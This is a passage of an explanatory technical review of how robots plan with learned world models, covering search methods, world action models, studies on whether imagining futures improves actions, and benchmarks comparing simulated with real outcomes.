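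In the gripper example, the score can be the squared miss, (a₁ + a₂ − 12)². The planner starts with two moves of 4 cm, which leave the gripper 4 cm short. The slope of the score is 2 × (8 − 12) = −8 for each move. If the planner changes each move by 0.2 times the slope, in the downhill direction, both moves grow by 1.6 cm and the gripper ends at 11.2 cm. A second adjustment brings it to 11.84 cm. The planner is now closer than any of the 12 random plans came, after two rollouts, each with a backward pass through the model to find the slope.

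Gradient descent is most useful for plans with many numbers to adjust and a score that changes smoothly. Contact often makes the score change abruptly. If a gripper closes 2 cm to the side of a cup, closing it slightly harder won't move the cup, so the slope is zero and gives the planner no direction. The search can also stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall, so planners usually start from many random plans at once. The slope is also only as accurate as the model. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that in a simulated maze, adjustments beyond about the tenth improved the predicted result but not the executed one.

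### Tree search

Sometimes a system chooses each action from a short list. A robot clearing a table might be able to move the cup, open the drawer, pick up the cube, put down whatever it is holding, or look from another angle. With five options at each of four steps, there are 625 possible sequences. Many of them begin with the same actions, so a planner can simulate each shared beginning once and then simulate the different continuations from that point.

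*Monte Carlo tree search* grows this tree unevenly, spending most of the computation on promising sequences. It repeats four steps: follow a branch that has done well or that the planner has rarely tried, simulate one more action at its end, estimate how good the new state is, and use that estimate to update the average of every branch along the path. MuZero searches this way in board games, where the moves are already discrete.

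Arm movements are continuous, so the planner must first reduce them to a limited set of candidates. *τ0-VLA* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues that runs Monte Carlo tree search over arm movements with a world model. *τ0-VLA* itself searches at a higher level, among subtasks described in words. It keeps several branches open and uses a network that estimates each branch's value to remove the weak ones. Tree search suits planning at this level because the order of the steps matters more than the gripper's exact path.

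### A learned value at the end of a short rollout

A planner with a short horizon cannot tell whether the state at the end of its rollout leads anywhere useful. TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang presented in 2024, adds a learned estimate of everything that comes later. It simulates three steps in a latent space and calculates

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

A higher score is better. Each r is the reward the model predicts for one step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and Q estimates the total reward from the third state onwards.

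Suppose a robot arm receives a reward only when a cube lands on a plate, about 40 steps away. Every three-step rollout earns zero, so all the plans would tie without Q. If Q is 0.6 for a rollout that ends with the gripper above the cube and 0.2 for one that ends beside the table, the planner can choose correctly without simulating the other 37 steps.

TD-MPC2's search resembles the cross-entropy method, except that better plans count for more in the average and a learned policy supplies some of the candidates. TD-MPC2 suits tasks that a machine will practise many times with a clear reward. Its value function, Q, is specific to the tasks it learned from, so a new goal generally needs new training, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC can start on one as soon as someone provides a picture of it.

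### Generating a video first and recovering the actions

Planning can also begin with the outcome. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "put the pepper on the plate", a video generator produces a clip of the task being done successfully. A network called an *inverse dynamics model* then turns the clip into motor commands by estimating the action that led from each frame to the next.

This lets people state goals in words, and the generator can learn from ordinary video without any record of robot actions, so only the inverse dynamics model needs robot data. But the clip shows the task succeeding even if no command could make that happen. If the generator shows a pepper sliding into the gripper by itself, the recovered actions will close the gripper without grasping the pepper.

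World action models reduce this risk by generating the frames and the actions together. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) describes a model that generates both step by step, with each influencing the other, and takes in new camera images as it goes. But the frames and actions can still fail to match. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes a policy based on Cosmos 3 that generated a video of a finished task and actions that failed when the team replayed them in a simulator.

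*EVO-WAM* therefore estimates the actions from the generated video and compares them with those the policy produced. The team applied this check to attempts whose videos a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text together) had classified as successful. When the two sets of actions agreed, replay succeeded in 92 of 107 cases, or 86%. When they didn't, it succeeded in 42 of 90, or 47%. A video that looked successful was therefore weak evidence by itself, but checking it against the policy's actions, which takes little compute, made the evidence considerably stronger.

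### Ranking a few good proposals

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) explains why random candidates are wasteful for robot arms. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss from searching only N candidates shrinks as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of quantities to choose. Halving this loss takes 2ᵈ times as many candidates, or 8 times for a position in space and 128 times for a seven-number command. Most of the extra candidates would also fail in the same way, for example by hitting the same obstacle.

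In one planner, a vision-language model picks a single target for the gripper, and a video world model predicts what will happen on the way there. If the predicted video shows the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, the vision-language model raises the target. The planner then simulates a small grid of neighbouring targets and asks the vision-language model to rank the results. Correcting the large error with one rollout lets the planner use the rest of the search to make the target more precise.

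A trained policy can supply the proposals as well. τ0-WM, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-WM*, built for robots from AGIBOT and other makers, combines a policy and a video simulator based on the same video generator. Its training data cover about 27,300 hours, including recordings of people steering robots and videos of people using their own hands. It chooses an action as follows:

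1. The policy proposes four *action chunks*, each a sequence of 30 commands.
2. The program adds noise to each chunk again and measures how well the policy can remove it. A small error means that the chunk resembles actions from the training data.
3. If the best chunk passes a set threshold, the robot executes it, and no simulation takes place.
4. If not, the simulator predicts a video and a task-progress score for all four chunks.
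5. The policy generates a new chunk, using the most promising of the four predicted futures as a guide, and the robot executes that.

The system therefore simulates only at difficult moments. Without simulation, the policy produces a chunk in about 220 milliseconds on one RTX 5090. However, the check in step 2 tests only whether an action is typical of the training data, so it can pass an action that is wrong for the robot's current scene.

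A rollout's progress score is the highest progress it reaches at any moment, so lifting a pen and then dropping it could, in principle, score as well as holding on to it. To counter this, training assigns negative scores to the whole of any failed stage. On two tasks with 20 attempts each, average success was 43% with no selection and 60% with both the check and the simulator.

The candidates can also come from memory. *WB-RSI* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a Unitree G1 humanoid a store of past movements, labelled by outcome. The program assembles a few candidates from standard movements and variations on earlier successes, then discards any that exceed the robot's limits or match a known failure. A video world model predicts the outcomes of the rest, and a task-specific scorer measures progress in the predicted frames, such as how high a box rises. If one candidate is clearly ahead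 and the box stays in view, the robot carries out that candidate. Otherwise, the program sends the current images to a large general-purpose model, which decides.

After each round of work, WB-RSI records the results in its memory without retraining any network. After ten rounds of moving boxes in simulation, it solved all 30 test layouts without simulating any candidates, because its memory already contained the useful choices. This is much like LeCun's proposal to turn deliberate skill into reflex, except that the skill is stored in a searchable record rather than in a policy's weights.

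### Planning at several timescales

Planners that look ahead in small steps have trouble with long tasks. In tests of V-JEPA 2-AC, researchers worked around this by supplying intermediate images. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchical planner that generates its own. It stacks several latent world models, and each level predicts in steps twice as long as those of the level below and keeps less detail. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the upper levels retain the robot's position but lose the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead.

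The system plans from the top level down. The top level uses gradient descent to find a coarse route whose last predicted state is close to the goal. The first state on that route becomes the sub-goal for the level below, which plans towards it in finer steps. The bottom level produces motor commands, the robot executes a few of them, and planning starts again from a new image.

On the maze, a single-level planner succeeded in 18% of attempts. Two levels raised this to 39% and three to 73%, with less computation, but a fourth lowered it to 63%. The gain seems to come from sub-goals that are close enough for short rollouts to reach, and from a more informative measure of distance at the upper levels. At the bottom level, almost every place far from the goal appears equally distant, while higher up the distance falls steadily along the corridors.

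The three-level model needs both sub-goals and a separate latent space for each level to reach its full success rate. When the researchers let the bottom level plan without sub-goals but measured its distance to the goal at a higher level, its success rate was only 22%. When they kept the sub-goals but used the same latent space for every level, the success rate was roughly half that of the full system.

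More levels also need longer recordings. In a block-pushing task, a model with three levels did badly, probably because many recorded episodes were too short to train the top level. H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical robot arm. The team has only compared its planned paths with those of human operators in DROID recordings, where adding a second level brought the planned paths closer to the operators' paths.

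Liu and colleagues found the search in H-JEPA erratic. They ran the three-level planner three times on the same 50 maze tasks, changing only the random actions it started from. It solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, and 46 of the 50 at least once. The last figure is better evidence that success depended on where the search started than that the planner had hidden ability, because a planner with an independent 72% chance of solving each task on each run would be expected to solve about 49 at least once.

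Their alternative, CriticJEPA, replaces most of the gradient search with learned proposals at every level. The proposal network trains on recorded stretches of movement, treating the state each one reached as its goal. H-JEPA's unchanged world model then ranks the proposals. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) also replaces the repeated optimisation with a learned proposer and picks the best of 32 candidates. Both appeared within about a month of H-JEPA, which suggests that research on these planners is moving quickly from search to learned proposals.

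### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

All these planners search each time the machine acts, whereas the Dreamer agents, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, simulate actions during training. They record real experience and fit a latent world model to it. The current policy then acts inside the model, starting from the recorded states, for a short stretch (15 steps in DreamerV3), and a second network estimates the reward beyond that point. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its imagined rewards. The agent then uses the improved policy to collect more experience in the real environment, and the cycle repeats.

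DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4, from later that year, learned a world model from recordings of people playing and trained its policy inside that model, without practicing in the game itself. It occasionally collected diamonds in the real game.

The approach also works on physical machines. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites DayDreamer, in which a four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour without a hand-built simulator. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists several newer systems that use a policy's failures to choose what the world model generates for further practice.

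Whether training a policy in imagination takes less computing time than planning each action depends on how often the machine repeats a task. Suppose the training takes 100 hours on the card that V-JEPA 2-AC uses for planning. At 16 seconds per action, the same card could plan 22,500 actions in that time, enough for 1,250 pick-and-place tasks of 18 actions each. A warehouse arm could pass that number of tasks within days, while a household robot given a new request might perform the task only once.

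## Does simulating first lead to better actions?

Simulating takes time, so it is worth doing only if it leads to a better action than the policy would have produced immediately. World action models make this easy to test, because engineers can switch off the imagined future and leave most of the network unchanged. Two teams ran this test in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions.

### Prediction in training and prediction before acting

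During training, predicting the next video frames may teach a world action model how objects move. When the robot acts, the generated frames may also show the model what to aim for. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by building four versions of one model. Each combines Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter video generator, with a smaller network that produces actions in chunks of 32.

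- *Fast-WAM* learns to predict both video and actions, but its action network never sees the future frames, even in training. When the robot acts, the video network processes the current image once and generates nothing.
- The *joint* version generates future frames and actions at the same time, and each influences the other.
- The *video-first* version generates the frames, then produces actions to match them.
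- The last version is Fast-WAM without any training in video prediction.

On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with more than 50 two-armed tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8% of attempts, the joint version in 90.6% and the video-first version in 91.3%. Without video prediction in training, success fell to 83.8%. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated single-arm tasks, the scores were 97.6%, 98.5%, 98.0% and 93.5%, in the same order. Learning to predict video raised success by about 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO, while generating video before acting lowered it by roughly a point or less on RoboTwin and raised it by a similar amount on LIBERO.

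The team also trained the models on 60 hours of demonstrations of a real robot folding towels. The version trained without video prediction succeeded in only 10% of attempts. The video-first version succeeded most often of the four, but Fast-WAM finished faster. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its actions, while the video-first version took 810.

The averages are similar, but results on individual tasks differ widely. In RoboTwin's randomised scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 97 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the video-first version. Fast-WAM moved a stapler onto a pad in 64 attempts, compared with 85 for the video-first version. Some of this may be luck in training, but imagined frames could well help with some tasks and interfere with others.

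### Unfamiliar tasks

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in surroundings the robot had not seen in training. It used the same video generator and an action network of the same size, but trained them on DROID, which has 95,000 recordings of Franka arms in 564 scenes. In three simulated tasks, such as putting a banana in a bin, the Fast-WAM design succeeded in 9.2% of attempts and the video-first design in 96.7%. In three tasks on a real arm, the success rates were 13.3% and 80.0%.

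One of the real tasks was to put three blocks in a bowl. The Fast-WAM design placed at least one block in 80% of attempts but never all three. In other attempts it picked up objects unrelated to the instruction, or missed a grasp and moved on to a different object.

| Test | Team | No imagined future | Video first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Yuan and colleagues | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| LIBERO | Yuan and colleagues | 97.6% | 98.0% |
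| LIBERO-PRO (altered tasks) | Kapoor and colleagues | 51.3% | 54.4% |
| DROID, unseen simulated tasks | Kapoor and colleagues | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| DROID, unseen real tasks | Kapoor and colleagues | 13.3% | 80.0% |

Both sets of results can be right because the tests differ in how far they depart from the training data. RoboTwin's randomised test scenes resemble its training data, since 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations came from scenes randomised in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues also found almost no difference on the original LIBERO tasks, and only a small gap on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions or the task itself. The gap was very large on DROID, where both the demonstrations and the test scenes were much more diverse.

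A likely explanation is that the video generator's training data covers far more of the world than the action network's. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the generator can still produce a sensible clip of a banana going into a bin. The action network then only has to reproduce the movement in the clip, which resembles what it did in training. Without the clip, it must infer from a single image both what should happen and how to move.

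Imagining the future made little difference when LIBERO-PRO moved the objects to new positions. The video-first design succeeded in 10.9% of attempts and the Fast-WAM design in 10.5%. The DROID tests also included π0.5, a vision-language-action policy from Physical Intelligence that generates no video. It succeeded in 65% of attempts at the simulated tasks, far more than the Fast-WAM design, so the results do not show that every policy needs to imagine a future. Fast-WAM's particular shortcut seems to transfer badly, at least as Kapoor and colleagues trained it.

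*OPENWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that the order of prediction and action makes little difference on familiar tasks. It compared four arrangements using the same video model. Average success on LIBERO was 98.6% with video first, 98.0% when future frames and actions could not influence each other, 97.6% with joint generation and 96.8% with actions first. The video model's training had a much larger effect. Training it on more than 10,000 hours of video, mostly of robots, and adapting it to predict forwards in chunks together raised the video-first version's success on LIBERO's longest tasks from 68.4% to 97.8%.

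### Imagining a future without drawing it

iWAM, the system that Kapoor and colleagues propose, keeps most of the benefit of an imagined future but never produces the video. It uses a property of *flow-matching* video generators, which turn random noise into a clip in many small steps. For a given image and instruction, each pattern of noise leads to exactly one clip. The noise therefore already determines the future, but an ordinary generator's first step doesn't reveal which future it will be. That step points towards an average of all the possible clips.

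The team trained the generator to cover the whole distance in one step, in either direction:

z_s = z_t + (s − t) · v

Here z_t is the video at noise level t, where 0 means a clean clip and 1 means pure noise, and v is the network's estimate of the average rate of change between levels t and s. Setting t = 1 and s = 0 turns noise into a clip, and swapping them turns a clip back into noise. The action network then learns as follows:

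1. The program takes a recorded clip and the actions that the robot performed in it.
2. One backward step converts the clip into the noise that would have generated it.
3. The video network starts a forward step from that noise, and the program copies its internal signals partway through.
4. The action network learns to produce the recorded actions from those signals.

When the robot acts, the program draws fresh random noise and runs the video network once. The action network uses the resulting signals, and the program discards the rest.

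Step 2 is needed because one scene can have several sensible futures. In one example, a randomly generated clip showed the gripper closing early around the arms of a pair of tongs, while in the recording it closed at the hinge. A network trained to produce the recorded actions from the generated clip's signals would learn little about how signals and actions correspond. A version of iWAM without step 2 succeeded in less than 3% of the simulated DROID tasks. It matched the full system on LIBERO-PRO, where the training demonstrations are more alike.

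iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of attempts at the unseen simulated tasks. A variant that generates actions more quickly reached 91.7% in simulation and 85.0% on the real arm, with about a sixth of the video-first design's latency. Its lead over the video-first design on the real arm (85% against 80%) is only three attempts out of 60, so the two are best regarded as equal. The speed comparison is, if anything, unfair to iWAM. The team timed the video-first design with two steps of action refinement but took its success rate from runs with eight.

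Each of these systems predicts one future and follows it, without comparing alternatives. The results therefore show that a prediction can guide an action, but not that choosing between several predictions leads to a better one. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that iWAM could score many noise patterns in parallel and pick the best, but they have not tried this.

### Choosing among several futures

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a robot could gain by choosing between several possible sets of actions, and how much of that gain it achieves when it chooses using existing scores. They studied *Cosmos Policy*, a world action model fine-tuned from a video generator. Each time it acts, Cosmos Policy outputs 32 actions, an image of the expected result and an estimate of how well the task will go, called its *learned value*. Different random noise produces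 different actions and a different image, so a robot can generate several pairs and choose one.

The experiment used RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks in which the team could return to exactly the same moment as often as it liked:

1. The team recorded 48 decision points in four tasks.
2. At each point, Cosmos Policy generated 16 candidates.
3. The simulator executed the first 16 actions of one candidate, after which the ordinary policy continued until it succeeded or ran out of time.
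4. The team restored the scene and repeated step 3 with the next candidate, for a total of 768 runs.

Choosing a candidate at random succeeded 68.9% of the time. A perfect selector, which picks a successful candidate whenever there is one, succeeded 79.2% of the time. No real robot could use such a selector, because it has to know the outcomes in advance, but 79.2% is the most that better selection could achieve with these candidates.

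The practical scoring methods produced none of this gain. Selecting by learned value led to success at 66.7% of the decision points, as did asking a vision-language model whether the predicted image showed progress. Choosing the image most similar to the current view led to success at 68.8%, about the same as chance.

The Oxford team then sampled 64 decision points from the early, middle and late parts of the tasks and executed all 32 actions at each point. Random choice succeeded at 50.2% of them, learned value at 51.6% and perfect selection at 59.4%. The small gain from learned value almost disappeared when the team broke ties between candidates at random. In another test, the team used the scores to choose from four candidates at every decision throughout whole tasks. Success was 66.8% with learned value and 65.9% with no selection. Depending on which tasks the team included, the difference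 ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.2.

### Three conditions for selection to help

The Oxford team proposes that selecting among candidates can help only if the candidates lead to different outcomes, the predictions show the difference, and the score ranks the better outcome higher.

Cosmos Policy's candidates rarely met the first condition. At 32 of the 48 original decision points, all 16 candidates succeeded, and at 10 they all failed. The choice could change the outcome at only six. The average gain from perfect selection over random choice is

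H = (1/N) Σ (1 − qₜ)

where N is the number of decision points, qₜ is the share of candidates that succeed at point t, and the sum covers only the points with mixed outcomes. At those six points, an average of 17.7% of candidates succeeded. This gives H = 6/48 × (1 − 0.177) = 0.103, the 10.3 points between 68.9% and 79.2%.

A planner cannot fix this just by making the candidates look more varied. When the team picked four candidates with very different movements from a pool of 32, perfect selection among them succeeded at 72.9% of points, the same as with the first four candidates drawn. Candidates that move differently can all fail, for example if a gripper misses a mug on the left in one and on the right in another.

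It is less clear how often the predictions met the second condition. The predicted images for a single decision differed by an average of only 0.6% across all pixels. That might be enough if the changed pixels show a mug inside the gripper instead of beside it. The team could not check because it had not kept images of the actual results of each candidate.

Yu and colleagues tested this condition more directly by running 16 action sequences from the same starting point in a simulator. They then had a model predict the result of each sequence and checked which of the 16 actual results each prediction most resembled. Predictions from a model trained only on successful demonstrations matched the correct result 21.1% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. For a model trained on alternative actions, including ones that did not complete the task, the figure was 71.3%. *Imagining Before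 Acting* (Pan, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, also reports that world models can make excellent predictions while ignoring the robot's actions. Demonstrations usually show one sensible action in each situation, so a model can often predict what comes next without using the action, but planning requires accurate predictions for actions the demonstrator did not take.

The scores also did badly on the third condition. At the six mixed points, selecting by learned value or by the vision-language model never produced a successful candidate, and selecting by image similarity produced one. Random choice would have produced about one, so with so few cases the scores may be no worse than random. In the whole-task tests, two of the scores based on a vision-language model rated all four candidates equally, one at 60% of decisions and the other at 79%, so the choice between them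 was arbitrary.

Selection has worked better with models and scores designed for it. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on random exploration as well as expert demonstrations, and used it to rank the proposals of a fixed policy. Their project page, *Strengthening Generative Robot Policies through Predictive World Modeling*, reports that 7 of 10 attempts at a real pushing task succeeded with ranking and 5 of 10 without. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance. *Latent World Models Enhance Imitation Learning with Foresight* provides stronger evidence. It reports a 29% improvement across three simulated and two real tasks with ForesightIL, a method that ranks a policy's proposals in a latent world model.

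ForesightIL, described in Pan's thesis, scores candidates by the estimated number of steps remaining to the goal, not by how similar the images look. This addresses the third condition because moving a cup away from a closed drawer then counts as progress towards opening it.

Planning can fail even with a good score if the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. In tests on 16 simulated tasks, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that a model could guide planning only when the target was close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

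### Agents that decide when to simulate

A general-purpose AI model could call a simulator only when the result is likely to be informative. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, letting them choose on each turn whether to take an action or try one in the simulator. The tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate a building, move objects with a simulated robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is permanently stuck.

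The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. The team also tested the models on questions about pictures. For these, the models could ask a video generator to show how a scene might change, but its output was sometimes unclear.

The agents varied widely in how often they simulated. In the four tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called the simulator at least once in 7% of attempts, GPT-5 in 21%, GPT-5-mini in 61% and Llama-4-Maverick in almost 100%. On the picture questions, five of the nine models called the video generator in less than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never called it.

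Access to a perfect simulator made most agents slightly worse. Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models and did not change for a seventh. Llama-4-Maverick, which simulated the most, had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, by one or two points. GPT-5 gained more on some tasks, rising from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. On the picture questions, accuracy changed by at most a point. Instructing agents to simulate before every action lowered average success across the models on all four tasks, and by more than optional use did.

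Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused the predictions in about 15% of cases. Some kept simulating and revising their plans without making progress, or lost track of the goal. On the picture questions, a model often sent a vague request, received an ambiguous image, and misread it. Models also tended to simulate only their first guess. If that guess was wrong, the video generator could still make it look plausible, which made the model more confident in it. The team recommends simulating several guesses and choosing the one that best fits the evidence, which is closer to what a planner does.

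Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often. The extra calls may not be the cause, because an agent that is already struggling may call it more. Each simulation also uses one of a limited number of turns, which leaves fewer for acting. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use the simulator better. There is some support for this, since GPT-5 had the highest average success of the nine models and was one of the two that gained.

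### When is the delay worth it?

Slow decisions matter most when objects are moving. A parcel on a conveyor belt at half a metre per second travels about 10 centimetres in the 190 milliseconds Fast-WAM takes, and about 40 centimetres in the 810 milliseconds the video-first version takes. It would travel 8 metres in the 16 seconds V-JEPA 2-AC needed to choose an action. With a stationary object, such as a towel on a table, the same delays only make the job take longer.

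A robot can spend less time waiting by computing its next actions while it carries out the current ones. Executing 16 actions at 15 per second takes just over a second, which is long enough for the video-first version to finish. But the new actions are based on an image that is 0.8 seconds old. If the towel slips from the gripper during that time, the robot will begin the next movement as if it were still holding the towel.

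How long a robot should deliberate also depends on how serious a failure would be. In the Oxford team's second experiment, perfect selection raised success by 9.2 percentage points. If a failed attempt takes one minute to repeat, that would save an average of 0.092 × 60 = 5.5 seconds per decision. The 1.4-point gain from learned value, if real, would save 0.8 seconds. If comparing simulated futures takes longer than the time it saves, the robot would do better to act without comparing them and start again when it fails.

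If a failure breaks something that takes an hour to replace, the same 1.4-point gain in success saves an average of about 50 seconds per decision. Slow simulation therefore makes more sense for irreversible actions, even when the gain is small. A robot could fold a towel without simulating first but run a simulation before it lifts a full jug over a laptop.

Simulating first wastes time, even when the stakes are high, if all the options lead to the same result, as they did at 42 of the Oxford team's 48 original decision points. Which decisions these are isn't known in advance, so the robot needs a quick test for when to plan. τ0-WM, for example, starts its simulator only when none of the policy's proposals sufficiently resembles its training data. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* describes a similar approach to driving, in which the planner searches for corrective actions when the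 ordinary policy begins to fail.

Pan tested a more direct version, adding a small predictor that uses the world model's internal signals to estimate how wrong its next prediction will be. The robot runs the full planner when the expected error is high and otherwise chooses its action with a method that needs less computation. This performed as well as planning at every step, with about half as much planning and up to half the computation. Pan's planner also did substantially better than the imitation policy alone on four simulated benchmarks and two real-robot tasks.

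This arrangement is odd because the full planner relies on the same world model whose prediction is in doubt. It can work if large expected errors occur mainly in unusual situations, where the policy's first proposal is also likely to be poor and a wider search has more to gain. It would work less well if the model were too inaccurate to rank the candidates meaningfully.

The test can also miss the decisions that most need planning. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a world model lost information about obstacles as it imagined 15 steps ahead. The planner estimated uncertainty from the disagreement between several predictions, but this disagreement scored only 0.52 at identifying obstacles, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A planner that used it to decide when to plan more carefully would have had little warning. Pan's predictor uses a different signal and may avoid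 this failure, but a robot in a dangerous setting would also need a rule based on the action itself, such as always simulating before it moves near a person.

### Why there is no general answer yet

Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, examined 160 benchmarks published between 2017 and 2026 and concluded that the field cannot yet answer that question. Answering it would require measuring the difference in success between two comparable policies on the same tasks, one that predicts before acting and one that acts directly. The test would also have to report results for each ability separately, because prediction might help a robot find a hidden object but not help it with a simple reach.

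Most benchmarks only partly test whether simulating first leads to better actions. Of the 160 benchmarks, 113 run a policy and count its successes, and 43 score predictions or generated video without carrying out any action. The other four turn predictions into executed actions, but none compares the result with a matching direct policy for each ability. In total, 138 benchmarks do not compare simulating first with acting directly, 11 do so partially and 11 do so explicitly.

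Even 11 may be too high. At least six of them appeared between 2019 and 2022, before the term "vision-language-action model" was in use, so they are very unlikely to have tested such a model against a world model, as the survey's definition requires. Five of those six also involve no executed actions.

However, the survey covers benchmarks, not individual experiments, and a team can build a careful comparison on an existing benchmark. Both the Fast-WAM team and Kapoor and colleagues did this, keeping the video generator and the action network's size constant. Their results show fairly clearly, though only for this type of model, that imagining a future helps little on familiar tasks and a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

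Comparisons with policies that never learned to predict video, such as π0.5, are much harder to interpret. On the simulated DROID tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of attempts and the video-first design in 96.7%. In the Fast-WAM towel-folding test, π0.5 succeeded more often than any of the world action models and finished sooner. π0.5 also differed from the models it was compared with in its training data and network, so neither result isolates the effect of prediction.

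## How closely do simulated outcomes match real ones?

Suppose a robot reaches for an apple but closes its gripper two centimetres too far to the left, so the apple stays on the table. A video world model, given the same starting image and motor commands, might generate a clip in which the arm moves exactly as commanded but the apple still rises with the gripper.

The clip has *visual realism*, since a viewer could take it for a recording. It also has *action obedience*, because the simulated arm makes the same movement as the real one, including the two-centimetre error. But the *physical outcome* is wrong. The clip also has no *decision value* for a planner comparing this grasp with a centred one, because the apple rises in both clips.

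A physically inaccurate prediction can still help with a decision. For example, the model underestimated how much the jug would spill, but the planner still chose the slow lift.

A false grasp can have little effect on standard video scores. An apple 40 pixels wide covers about 0.4% of a 640 by 480 image, so a clip with the apple in the wrong place can still match the recording almost everywhere else. Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) found in *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* that these scores also agree poorly with human judgements of robot videos.

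### Replaying real actions in seven models

The most direct test so far appeared in October. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, replayed recorded actions in seven world models and compared the results with what had really happened:

1. A person steers a robot through about two minutes of manipulation attempts, while cameras record the scene and a computer logs every command.
2. The world model receives the first image and the full list of commands, and generates the whole episode without any later camera images to correct it.
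3. Annotators divide the recording into segments, one for each attempt. The last frame of a segment shows how the attempt ended.
4. A vision-language model checks the same moment in the generated video against a written description of the real result, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper".

The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The 335 test episodes include 100 on the AgiBot G2 robot, 75 on a two-armed robot called YAM and 100 performed by human hands. A policy controlled the G2 in the other 60. About 40% of the segments in the human-operated episodes are failures. The team first trained the models tested on the G2 on 1,779 shorter episodes. About 20% of the segments in those episodes were failed or clumsy, so the training data included some failures.

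WorldOracle has four measures, each scored from 0 to 100:

- *Physical state correctness* is the share of the written descriptions that the generated video satisfies.
- *Interaction spatial alignment* measures how closely the arm and objects follow their real paths.
- *Key interaction area fidelity* compares appearance only in the parts of the image that the arm and objects really occupied, so an accurate background earns nothing.
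- *Multi-view action coherence* checks the arm's position from all three cameras, for models that generate all three views.

The overall score in the table below is the average of the measures that use only the main camera, so it excludes multi-view coherence. The results are for human-operated episodes on the G2.

| Model | Physical outcome, first 30 seconds | Physical outcome, whole episode | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, whole episode |
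|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.54 | 60.26 | 73.86 | 63.33 |
| IRASim | 55.64 | 42.06 | 49.20 | 35.04 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.15 | 38.31 | 49.59 | 30.40 |
| DreamDojo | 53.32 | 37.97 | 50.56 | 27.08 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.12 | 33.43 | 53.99 | 26.60 |

The remaining two models, JointControlVideo and OSCAR, were run only on the human-hand test, without extra training. JointControlVideo's overall score fell from 44.40 to 29.41, and OSCAR's fell from 42.71 to 27.59.

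Roughly 60% of segments really succeeded, and a model that always imagined success would get those right. Four of the five models in the table scored between 33 and 42 for physical outcomes over whole episodes. The comparison is approximate because a segment can have several descriptions, but these models must also have got many of the successes wrong, so imagining success too often explains only part of their errors.

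The models predicted the arm's movement much better than the objects' movement. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm alignment and 45.4 for object alignment, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Objects are harder to predict because their paths depend on contact, while the arm's path follows fairly directly from the commands. In one drawer test, the predicted motion was close to the real motion (80.8), but the video showed a drawer still open that the robot had closed, so the prediction scored zero for physical outcome.

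GE-Sim 2.0's large lead may be partly due to its input, which includes images marking where the gripper should appear as well as numerical actions. It also had an advantage on the G2 because it had trained on AgiBot's earlier, similar G1. Several of the WorldOracle researchers work at AgiBot. On YAM, GE-Sim 2.0's overall lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds shrank from about 20 points to 7, and over whole episodes Cosmos 3 predicted physical outcomes better, by 62.85 to 49.37.

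The scores seem trustworthy. When 119 people compared pairs of predictions with the real recording, their preferences agreed with the scores from the four measures in 88% to 93% of cases.

### How errors accumulate

Cosmos 3's overall score for the whole episode was half its score for the first 30 seconds. Such models generate a long video in pieces, starting each new piece from the images they have just produced. If one piece ends by wrongly showing an apple in the gripper, the next will probably show the robot carrying it to a bowl.

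If a model predicts each interaction correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of predicting ten interactions in a row correctly, and a 36% chance of predicting twenty. For a 95% chance of getting all ten right, it would need an accuracy of 99.5% per interaction.

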